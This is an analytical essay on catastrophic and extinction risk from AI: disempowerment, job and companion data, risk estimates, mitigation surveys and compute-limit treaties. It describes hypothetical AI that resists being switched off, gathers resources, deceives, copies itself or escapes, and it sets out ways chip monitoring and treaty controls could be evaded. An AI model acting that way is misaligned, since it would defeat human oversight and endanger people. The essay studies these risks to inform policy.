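*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) is about whether people will still be needed, even if they keep their skills. It starts from the idea that economies and governments serve ordinary people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers. Rulers need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and obey orders, so they have to give them something in return.

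AI could end companies' and governments' dependence on workers one job at a time. Each replacement makes sense to whoever makes it, and a company or state that refuses may lose to a competitor that doesn't. A government that gets its revenue from taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens, much like a government funded by oil. People who have lost economic power then find it harder to regain it through politics, because the owners of the AI can pay for lobbying and media. The end state would be permanent disempowerment, which could become extinction if people can no longer afford food. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart that runs from widespread AI use through lost jobs to people who cannot meet their basic needs.

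No AI has to rebel for this to happen, and Kulveit and colleagues think it could happen without any single great advance in AI. This makes it hard to say when it would be too late, because people might lose the ability to object slowly, without any dramatic event. That loss resembles the captive state that Alfour described.

The step from "not needed" to "powerless" is the most doubtful. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to upset them because they vote and own property. Norway stayed a democracy after finding oil because it already had strong democratic institutions. These examples suggest that people can keep power without being economically necessary if they first secure their rights and their share of the income. But pensioners live in societies that still need workers, so the examples don't show that this would work if almost nobody were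 needed.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies a common assumption in such scenarios, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their power. This assumption needs more defence than it usually gets. Chip factories depend on investors, customers and political peace, and a country where most people have just lost their incomes might not provide them.

### AI as a normal technology

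Arvind Narayanan, one of the three critics who argued in 2023 that extinction was not the urgent problem, set out an opposing view with his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they think its effects arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, which is much more slowly than laboratories improve the technology. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since they compare AI to electricity, which changed almost everything.

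Narayanan and Kapoor treat inventing a method, building useful products with it, and adopting those products as separate stages. Factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever mistakes are dangerous, since hospitals and regulators will demand evidence first. They expect that people can adapt in the meantime, and that more and more jobs will consist of supervising AI.

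The colonoscopy results matter for their last point. A supervisor has to notice when the AI is wrong, which requires the skill that people may lose by relying on AI. Their optimism therefore depends on employers deliberately maintaining that skill.

Slow adoption also does not by itself prevent gradual disempowerment, which could still happen over forty years. It gives people time to respond, but this helps only if they use that time.

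The evidence from 2026 doesn't fully support either view. Medicine looks much as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. In a Swedish trial of breast screening that Sánchez reviews, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading the scans by 44%, but radiologists still read them. A widely used model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did poorly when outsiders checked it, scoring 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Customer service has adopted AI less cautiously, as DoorDash's 25 families of Chinese models show, and software companies have moved faster still. AI spreads quickly where mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct, and so far these are also mostly the uses that companies can reverse.

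The Swedish result is a small example of the first step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument, since hospitals need fewer hours of human work for the same screening. There is little sign of the later steps. Governments still depend on taxes from people's work, and American politicians campaigned on voters' fears about AI in the November elections. But the argument describes a slow process, so evidence from the early years can't refute it. The limited sign of later steps mostly shows that there is still time to act.

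### Jobs, companions and lawsuits

American job figures show harm to some people but no general collapse. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, Fortune reported in December. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with around 1.7 million total layoffs and dismissals in the US in a typical month. Goldman also says AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design and customer service, but estimates that data centre construction has added 319,000 jobs above the trend. According to HRD America, unemployment was 4.0% in November, though hiring had stalled and payrolls shrank by 6,000.

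Layoff counts miss people who were never hired, and companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. People who did lose their work to AI have already been harmed, and some of that harm may be irreversible, because economists have long found that people who lose a steady job in a mass layoff often earn less for a decade or more. These figures don't show that further job losses are unavoidable.

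The figures on AI companions are harder to interpret. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in a study 404 Media reported in November 2026. Of those surveyed, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, but lonely people may be more likely to look for a friend of any kind. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. These figures are not evidence that AI companions have caused harm or that any harm is irreversible, but they are a good reason to follow the same people for several years. Researchers should include younger children, since a Common Sense Media survey found that nearly half of Americans aged 9 to 12 have used a chatbot or AI companion.

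Lawsuits allege much more serious harm. According to Tech Policy Press, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They accuse it of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, even though it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

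A lawsuit is an accusation, so the number of suits doesn't measure how much harm ChatGPT has done. If courts find that it contributed to a death, nobody can undo that harm. Such a finding wouldn't mean that more deaths are inevitable, because OpenAI hosts ChatGPT and can change how it answers every user at once. No court could make the same change to an AI companion that a teenager runs from open weights on a laptop.

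## Estimating the risk of extinction and how much of it can be prevented

Extinction would leave nobody to respond, unlike the harms described so far, after which people could still sue, retrain or switch the software off. No technology has caused human extinction, so there are no past cases to calculate a frequency from. Estimating the probability means reasoning about how extinction might happen, or asking people who have done that reasoning. Estimates range from well under 1% to more than 50%.

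### How AI could kill everyone

The usual argument that AI could cause extinction has four steps: someone builds AI far more capable than people, the AI's goals conflict with human survival, it gains the means to kill nearly everyone, and nobody stops it. Preventing any one of these steps prevents extinction by this route.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that nothing will hold AI at the human level, and that systems as general as people would probably lead quickly to superintelligence. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe the usual mechanism, in which AI becomes able to improve AI and each improvement speeds up the next. They add that even without superintelligence, millions of AIs of roughly human ability might win a conflict with people if they controlled weapons and much of the economy.

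This step fails if the science proves too hard or if governments ban the research. Frontier models now carry out long tasks on their own, which weakens some sceptics' claim that larger language models will never learn to plan. Sceptics also argue that developers will run out of human text to train the models on. Irving told the podcast host Tom Reed that he expects full superintelligence in roughly two to three years. A ban could still stop development, but nearly every capable country would have to give up something it wants.

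The best-known case that a superintelligence would have the wrong aims is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president. Developers adjust a model's parameters until it behaves well in training, rather than writing aims into it, and many different aims could produce the same good behaviour there. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplies energy. People then invented sweeteners that supply none. An AI with similarly odd aims could endanger people without hating them. Staying switched on and gathering resources would help it achieve almost any aim, and people need some of the same resources and might try to switch it off.

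In a 2019 essay for Scientific American, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun answered fears of this kind by arguing that AI never had to evolve, so it has no survival instinct and no urge to dominate. That is a good answer to people who imagine ambitious machines, but it doesn't address the argument about resources, which needs no such urge. A newer and stronger objection is that language models learn from human writing, so they may be better placed than earlier kinds of AI to interpret what people want. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) recounts how Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, put this objection to Soares on stage in March 2026.

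A model can understand what people want without wanting it too. The reassuring evidence also comes from models whose work people can still check. Irving expects a crucial change once models pass human intelligence, because people will no longer be able to tell good work from bad, and the models will increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors. Nobody has given a strong argument that models will keep behaving well after that change, or proved that they can't.

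Sceptics' strongest argument is that killing everyone would be difficult. In RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Michael Vermeer and two colleagues examined three methods: nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate overheating of the planet with industrial gases. They thought that even an all-out nuclear war would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000, many of them in remote places. To cause extinction, an AI would have to have extinction as a goal, control the necessary physical systems, get people to help without realising what they were helping with, and keep itself running after everyone was dead. They couldn't show that AI would definitely be able to cause extinction by any of the three methods, but they couldn't rule it out either.

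Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that someone who plays a much stronger chess program can't predict its moves but can predict who will win. This comparison assumes that intelligence determines outcomes in the physical world as completely as it does in chess, even though acting in the physical world can require building factories first. RAND's condition that the AI must want extinction seems too strict, since people have wiped out many species by clearing land for farms, without wanting to. The RAND report is therefore good evidence that killing everyone is much harder than killing a great many people, but weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do with decades and its own industry.

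All three methods of killing everyone would take a long time to prepare, which would give people chances to notice and stop it. People did notice this summer's break-ins by AI agents, but those agents were far less capable than the AI in the argument. Cappelen and colleagues point out that more powerful AI requires more reliable means of detecting and disabling it, and they doubt that reliability can keep up.

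In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball rejects the whole story as one that the AI industry has imposed. AI companies may well gain from sounding powerful, which is a reason to discount what their executives say. But that motive doesn't refute any of the four steps, and it applies poorly to Irving, who has left the companies and wants them to pause.

The chain also leaves out other routes to catastrophe. Barnett and Scher (2025), researchers at MIRI, think catastrophe is highly likely on the present course, and they count misuse by rogue actors, war between great powers and permanent authoritarian rule as causes alongside the loss of control. Rejecting the chain's step about the AI's aims, as some sceptics do, does not address the risk of a war or of a terrorist using an engineered disease.

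### Why people who agree on so much give such different numbers

Cappelen and colleagues instead ask how humanity could survive, and they find four ways. AI might never become extremely powerful, either because the science is too hard or because humanity bans the research. If it does become extremely powerful, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that would destroy humanity. Each of these is a layer of protection, and humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. To get the overall probability of that, they estimate the chance that each layer fails given that the earlier ones have failed, then multiply the four estimates.

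If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of holding, the probability of disaster is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. If each has a 10% chance of holding, the probability is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. If each has a 90% chance, it is one in ten thousand.

Irving's overall figure of 50% is what someone would get by giving each layer a 16% chance of holding. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 0.38% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, which corresponds to 75% for each layer. Their totals differ by a factor of about 130, although 16% and 75% are the sort of disagreement that two sensible people might have about an election. (The match is loose, because Cappelen and colleagues look thousands of years ahead and count a drastic fall in population or a loss of human autonomy as disaster too.)

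The multiplication has to use the chance that people catch a dangerous AI *given* that it is extremely powerful and has hostile goals, which is surely lower than the chance of catching an ordinary faulty program. This condition is easy to forget, and people who forget it end up too optimistic. How the question is divided also affects how likely survival seems. Cappelen and colleagues say openly that they want sceptics to have to explain how humanity survives, and a list of four survival stories, each with its own difficulties, makes survival look doubtful. A list of four steps to destruction makes survival look more likely, because each step seems like one more thing that has to go wrong.

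Irving says he isn't claiming precision with his 50%, and that he means to highlight how many basic debates about AI remain unresolved. But ignorance alone doesn't lead to 50%, because someone who had no idea about any of the four steps and gave each an even chance would arrive at 6%. To reach 50%, Irving has to think that most of the steps are likely and that the doubt lies mainly in one or two of them.

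The same arithmetic gives a more encouraging result for the preventable share, the fraction of the risk that the best feasible measures would remove. Suppose someone gives the four steps to destruction probabilities of 80%, 40%, 60% and 50%, for a total risk of 9.6%. If alignment research halved the chance that the AI's aims conflict with human survival, the total would fall to 4.8%. If better monitoring then cut the chance that nobody stops the AI from 50% to 30%, the total would fall to 2.9%, so together the two measures would remove 70% of the risk. Halving the probability of one step halves the total whether it started at 50% or 0.4%, so people who disagree widely about the danger can agree about how much of it is preventable.

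The measures may fail together. A company that skips alignment research because it is racing a competitor will probably skimp on monitoring too. People can also halve the probability of a step only if they have some control over it. Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. In their view, current alignment research removes almost none of the risk, while not building superintelligence removes nearly all of it.

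### What the published estimates measure

The estimates people quote most often answer different questions.

| Who answered | Event | By when | Condition | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Experts in a forecasting tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | None | Median about 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | None | Median 0.38% |
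| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction caused by AI | Within a decade | None stated | Above 10% |
| Irving, October 2026 | Everyone dies because of AI smarter than humans | No date, but decided within two to ten years | None | About 50% |
| Audience at a Harvard talk, March 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date | AI companies carry on largely unimpeded | Median 40–60% before the talk, 60–80% after |
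| 241 language models, November 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date | None | Median 10% |

The 2023 survey is now mainly of historical interest, because its respondents had not seen anything like the AI agents of 2026. They also disagreed widely. Their median answer was 5%, but the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers ran from 0% to 70%, and a minority of very high answers pulled the mean up to three times the median. Other researchers in the same survey were asked a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment that happens because humans cannot control AI, and their median was 10%. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the wording, or chance differences between the groups who got each question, must have shifted the medians by at least a few percentage points.

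Participants in the 2022 tournament debated for months, but the experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI still differed by a factor of about eight. Superforecasters have the better record on short-term questions, but nobody has a record of predicting extinction. Both groups also underestimated how fast AI would improve.

Hubinger's estimate is lower than Irving's, but it is among the most alarming in the table because it covers only ten years and comes from someone who works at Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, he considers current models low-risk, so he must expect most of the danger to come from future models.

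One person can also have two estimates of the risk. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited AI scientists, as saying that he would tell governments there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years. It also quotes an April 2024 statement in which he put the risk at more than 50%. Hinton has explained that the higher figure is his own impression, and that he lowers it out of respect for colleagues who disagree. Either figure would be a reasonable answer to a survey that asked only for "your estimate", and readers of the survey couldn't tell which one he had given.

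The Harvard figures come from 89 of the roughly 180 people who attended a talk by Soares on his book. They had chosen to come, and their median answer was already around 50% before he spoke. Kestin and Soares asked them to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded, so their answers should be higher than their estimates would be without that assumption.

The jump in the median from about 50% to about 70% exaggerates how far the talk moved respondents, because they chose from seven ranges and the median crossed from one to the next. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. An hour with a persuasive speaker can evidently change a newcomer's estimate a good deal,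 which is a reason to give newcomers' estimates little weight, whether high or low.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the question that the researchers had answered in 2023. The middle 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers', and the likeliest cause, in most of their answers, was that people would lose control of AI. Nobody should count this as 241 independent opinions, because the models learned from much the same text, including reports of the human surveys. Surveys, experts, forecasters or the like were mentioned in 18% of the models' explanations. Kauk thinks the models are plausibly repeating an average of what people have written, shaped by their developers' later training.

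Two of Kauk's results are harder to explain that way. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for a typical model at the cheap end of the price range to 13.2% at the expensive end. Models that reasoned for longer gave about the same best guess but allowed for higher risks. Either pattern might reflect some insight, or only differences in how companies train their most expensive models.

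### Why nobody should average them

The seven answers in the table average about 18%, taking 50% for the Harvard audience before the talk and 10% for Hubinger. That average isn't the probability of any particular outcome, because the answers are to different questions. They differ in whether they include permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, whether they cover a decade or all of future time, and whether they assume that nobody restrains AI companies. One person could consistently believe in a 2% chance of extinction by 2036, a 5% chance by 2100, and a 25% chance of extinction or disempowerment at any time if nobody intervenes. Those estimates average about 11%, which isn't the person's answer to any of the three questions.

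Averaging also counts some opinions twice, since the language models' estimates repeat the researchers' views. It also requires choosing between the mean and the median, and readers may not notice that choice. If nine people say 2% and one says 90%, the median is 2% and the mean is 10.8%, and a reader couldn't tell from either figure that the group disagrees widely.

Someone who needs a number should choose the event, the date and the condition, and then look for estimates that match, though very few will. In the table, only the tournament's two medians and Hubinger's figure are for extinction alone within a stated period. They range from 0.38% over most of a century to above 10% in a decade, so finding out which step in the chain the estimators disagree about will help a decision-maker more than averaging their estimates.

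### What experts think cheap measures would achieve

None of these estimates shows how much of the risk people could remove. Measuring that requires asking each person to estimate the risk twice, once with new measures and once without them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) collected both estimates from 272 experts in 37 countries, but for catastrophes rather than extinction.

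The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk, and each rated the severity only of those in their own field. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was in the next five years. They did this for business as usual and again for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts.

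Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, all 24 stayed at 5% or more, but only five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization.

For AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people, designing weapons or copying itself, the probability fell from 21.5% to 12%. The preventable share is therefore 9.5/21.5, or 44%.

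| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Preventable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% | About 47% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Loss of privacy | Between 5% and 18% | Between 5% and 10% | At most about 62% |

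For loss of privacy, the results that Saeri and colleagues state in words give only a range for the share of the risk that mitigations would prevent. Privacy isn't among the five risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations, and no risk fell below 5%, so its remaining risk is between 5% and 10%. Four other risks had the largest drops, of 8 to 10 points, so privacy's drop can't have been much more than 8 points. A fall from 13% to 5% would give the highest possible share, about 62% (8/13), and a very small drop would give a share close to zero. The exact figure can be calculated from the experts' answers, which are public.

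The limits are wide, but the experts as a group did not share two popular opinions about privacy: that the worst outcome, a "total surveillance state or global loss of privacy", is already certain, and that cheap measures would remove nearly all of the risk. One expert on the panel expected sensible precautions, such as keeping less data, to make the severe and catastrophic cases rarer, but expected large leaks to stay common because AI use is growing. This agrees with the earlier calculation for personal data, in which exposure depended mostly on how much new data companies collect.

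### How far to trust the shares

The experts may be too pessimistic. Many volunteered for a survey about AI risk, they rated their own specialities, and none had to show a record of accurate forecasting. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that in long-range forecasting, experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Pessimism would affect the preventable share less than the probabilities themselves. If every expert had doubled both probabilities out of anxiety, for example, the share would be the same.

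However, a share calculated from average probabilities mostly reflects the views of the most worried people. Suppose one expert thinks mitigations would cut a risk from 40% to 20%, and another thinks the risk is 2% and mitigations would do nothing. The average risk falls from 21% to 11%, so the preventable share is 48%, close to the first expert's 50% even though the second expert's is 0%.

Saeri and colleagues didn't tell the experts which measures to imagine. They kept the description short on purpose, and they admit that different experts may have pictured different packages of policies. They also didn't ask which measures would work, so the 44% figure reflects a judgement that something affordable would help a good deal. On misalignment, one panellist thought current approaches would reduce the risk only "by a relatively small amount".

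The estimated shares of risk that can be prevented are probably too low in one respect, because they cover only pragmatic measures, which are cost-effective but not the best feasible ones. A halt to frontier AI development, for example, would cost far more but might remove far more of the danger.

The different risks also overlap. An AI that helps someone make a bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports the researchers' warning against combining the figures into one. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would make at least one catastrophe 85% likely. If all eighteen described the same event, the figure would be 10%. The experts weren't asked how much the risks overlap, so we can't tell from the survey where the overall probability falls between these two figures.

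### Catastrophe is not extinction

The survey's threshold for a catastrophe is far below extinction, so people who cite it as evidence about human survival are misreading it. A risk qualifies if it would kill more than a million people (a million is about one in 8,000 of the people alive) or do $100 billion in damage. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, experts had to judge each risk by its most severe kind of harm, so financial damage alone could make a risk catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks already do more damage than that every year. If an expert added up five years of losses, online crime costing $20 billion a year would reach even the higher threshold.

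Stricter definitions produce much lower estimates. Saeri and colleagues note that in forecasting tournaments where an event had to kill about 800 million people to count, estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. These are at least sixty times lower than the 21.5% estimate for dangerous capabilities. Some of the gap comes from asking different people, but a good part must come from raising the threshold from a million deaths to 800 million. Extinction would mean ten times as many deaths again, and RAND's analysis suggests that killing the last survivors would be harder than killing most of the others.

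An estimate of how much catastrophic risk can be prevented doesn't apply to extinction either, because measures that prevent smaller disasters may be of little use against extinction. Better screening of orders for synthetic DNA would stop many people who want to make a disease with a chatbot's help, but it would do little to stop a superintelligence that ran its own laboratory. Conversely, an international halt to frontier development might prevent most of the extinction risk while criminals went on using existing models.

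The 44% does show that in late 2025 a large group of specialists, many of them worried, didn't think the most dangerous uses of AI were beyond anyone's control. A similar survey on how likely extinction would be with and without a few named measures would be more useful than another poll about the overall probability.

### Does a small yearly risk make disaster certain?

Without making any such estimate, some people conclude that extinction can't be avoided. They argue that if there is even a small risk every year, disaster must come eventually. Bertrand Russell made this argument about nuclear weapons, comparing humanity to a man on a tightrope who may be safe for ten minutes but not for two hundred years.

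If the risk of disaster stays constant at 1% a year, the chance of avoiding disaster for a century is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37%, so the chance of disaster is 63%. Over 500 years, it is more than 99%.

But the conclusion depends on the risk staying constant. If it starts at 1% and falls by a tenth every year, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on, the yearly risks never add up to more than 10%. Because disaster can strike only once, the total chance of it is slightly lower, about 9.5%, and nearly all of that falls within the first 50 years.

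| Yearly risk | Total after 10 years | Total after 100 years | Total for all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 100% |
| Starts at 1%, falls by a hundredth each year | 9.2% | 47% | 63% |
| Starts at 1%, falls by a tenth each year | 6.3% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

If the yearly risk of extinction falls by 1% of its value each year, humanity has a real chance of surviving forever, but it has no such chance if the risk never falls. After a decade, the risk would be almost the same in either case. Nobody can measure it to within 1% of its value, so we couldn't distinguish the two cases by observing the risk over the next ten years.

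It is also not enough to show that disaster is certain eventually, because it may be too far away to matter to any decision. If the risk were 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, disaster would be certain eventually, because the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit. But the sum grows so slowly that the chance of disaster within the first thousand years would be only about 7%.

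There is no good evidence that the yearly risk from AI falls by a tenth each year, and for now it is probably rising. A risk that began at 1% and grew by a tenth each year would reach a total of 44% in 20 years. The falling-risk calculation shows only that people who say disaster is eventually certain have assumed, without proving it, that nobody will ever bring the risk down. Extending a short-term estimate also requires an assumption about later risk. Hubinger's 10% in a decade becomes 54% by 2100 if the danger continues at the same rate, but stays close to 10% if the years after that decade are safe.

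Many people who worry about superintelligence expect the second pattern, because they think of its arrival as a single dangerous period. If people go extinct during that period, there is no later risk to add. If they get through it with an AI that reliably does what they want, that AI could help guard against later dangers, and the yearly risk would drop sharply.

A permanent ban on superintelligence fits Russell's tightrope better. Cappelen and colleagues require a ban to hold for thousands of years. If a ban had a one in a thousand chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 63% chance of collapsing within a thousand years. Supporters of a ban can reply that its collapse need not lead to extinction, since countries could restore it, and that even a century-long ban would give researchers far longer to work on alignment than Irving thinks they have now.

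## Finding the point after which AI development could not be restrained

A ban on superintelligence works only if governments can enforce it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines when they would lose that ability. It covers whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided that the danger was unacceptable, not whether they want to restrain it today.

The point after which AI development could not be restrained depends on the means of restraint. Barnett assumes a plan based on a draft treaty that he and three colleagues at MIRI published in 2025.

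### The plan for restraint

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that a coalition led by the United States and China stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing AI. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the most advanced Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

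The plan centres on a *training compute threshold*, a legal limit on how much calculation a developer may use to train one model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and does not restrict smaller ones. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the upper limit by mid-2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which used three times the limit.

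Enforcing such a limit requires knowing where the chips are. Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared data centres that inspectors can visit. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. These 16 chips would take a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, so the owner of a cluster this small could hardly break the main limit.

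The coalition would also track each new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. This looks feasible because so few companies are involved. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes one of the machines needed to produce them.

Limits on chips would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to do more with fewer chips. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or undermine the monitoring, but allows work on particular uses such as medical diagnosis. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research, so governments could check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Because the United States and China would not trust each other, inspectors from both countries would have to approve each monitored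 training run.

### Why training is easier to police than use

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 chips is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000, but that finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Once trained, the model can run on a few chips. An inspector would also have to distinguish dangerous uses from the harmless ones the agreement is supposed to allow.

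Deleting a dangerous model would not solve the problem. Barnett points out that the weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and that normal training leaves many copies on different machines. Even a developer that had destroyed every copy could not prove it to a rival country. The plan is therefore far easier to carry out if it begins before anyone has trained a dangerous model. After that, governments would also have to monitor how people use AI, including on small clusters.

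### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett calls the models that governments need to prevent "catastrophically dangerous". He includes any model that could itself cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build one that could, or be modified to do either.

He describes fifteen pathways, in four groups, by which governments could lose the option of restraining AI development, and grades how hard each pathway would be to reverse.

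| Group | What goes wrong | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Governments cannot track existing chips | Difficult |
| Hardware | Governments cannot track newly made chips | Difficult |
| Hardware | Someone subverts the monitoring of chips | Reversible |
| Thresholds | Developers learn to spread training across many small sites | Difficult |
| Thresholds | Better methods keep reducing the compute needed | Almost impossible |
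| Thresholds | A new kind of AI needs far less compute, or models become dangerous by running for longer | Almost impossible |
| Thresholds | Limits on research fail | Difficult |
| Dangerous models | Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | Its weights become public, or someone steals them | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | A model that can survive and spread without human help gets loose | Almost impossible |
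| Politics | Society depends on AI, or the public wants more of it | Difficult |
| Politics | AI companies gain political influence | Reversible |
| Politics | States refuse international inspection | Reversible |
| Politics | Nobody deters or punishes violations | Reversible |
| Politics | War breaks out, or more countries become important in AI | Difficult |

Three of the four pathways that Barnett calls reversible are political. By his grading, political will is among the easier things to recover, although people who say it is too late to stop AI often point to its absence, as Alfour did. Barnett's precedent is the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The pathways he considers almost impossible to reverse involve knowledge and copies. For example, a government cannot make the world forget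 a cheaper way to train a model.

The grades are one researcher's judgements, and he gives no explicit criteria for them. At least one is debatable, because he grades losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse but writes elsewhere in the paper that widespread proliferation of chips "might be effectively irreversible".

A reversible failure can cause an irreversible one before it is corrected. Barnett marks eight of the other fourteen pathways as possible direct causes of someone training a dangerous model, and two of the eight, subverted monitoring and refused inspections, have the mildest grade. If a government refused inspections until 2029 and then allowed them, a rival might have trained a dangerous model in 2028.

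### How quickly a threshold wears out

A compute threshold becomes less effective as developers learn to reach the same ability with less compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024.

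Suppose a dangerous model needs G times as much compute as the largest unmonitored cluster can provide. The number of years until the cluster is big enough is

t = ln(G) / ln(g)

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train its 2025 model Grok 4, though it labels the figure speculative. Sixteen H100 chips can perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, about a thousandth as much, so a thousandfold gap is a reasonable starting point.

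| g | Years until a thousandfold gap closes | Time gained by halving the largest unmonitored cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 17.0 | 21 months |
| 3 | 6.3 | 8 months |
| 10 | 3.0 | 4 months |
| 60 | 1.7 | 2 months |

Scher and colleagues think it might become necessary to lower the permitted size from 16 H100s to 8, but this would add only a few months if progress is fast. Cutting g from 10 to 1.5 would add fourteen years. That difference is the best argument for the limits on research, which they admit are "normally a bad idea".

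The starting gap is uncertain too, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. Grok 4 did not cause a catastrophe, so the true figure may be much higher, and a millionfold gap would take twice as long to close. But the gap for models as capable as Grok 4 has already shrunk. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored about the same as Grok 4 on Epoch AI's capabilities index (146 against 147) after training with 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a hundredth of Grok 4's compute. That is about eight times what 16 H100s can do in a year. The remaining gap would close in late 2027 if g is 3, and would have closed by now if g is 10.

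So the draft's limit on small clusters may no longer stop someone from training a model as good as the frontier models of mid-2025. How much this matters depends on whether such models are dangerous. It also suggests that a limit chosen in 2025 would need revising before any treaty came into force.

### Why estimates of g differ so much

Barnett gives a range of 3 to 60. The lower figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which used models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training, the first stage of training. Aaron Scher, the first author of the draft agreement, estimated the higher figure in a 2025 post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, using models from 2023 to 2025 and including some of the gains from later stages.

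Scher measured how fast the compute needed to reach each of several levels of ability fell, using the models that had reached each level with less compute than any before them. It fell about twofold a year at one level and almost 30,000-fold a year at another. The median was 16-fold, and an average weighted by his own judgement was 60-fold. He did not fully believe either number, and expected about a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200.

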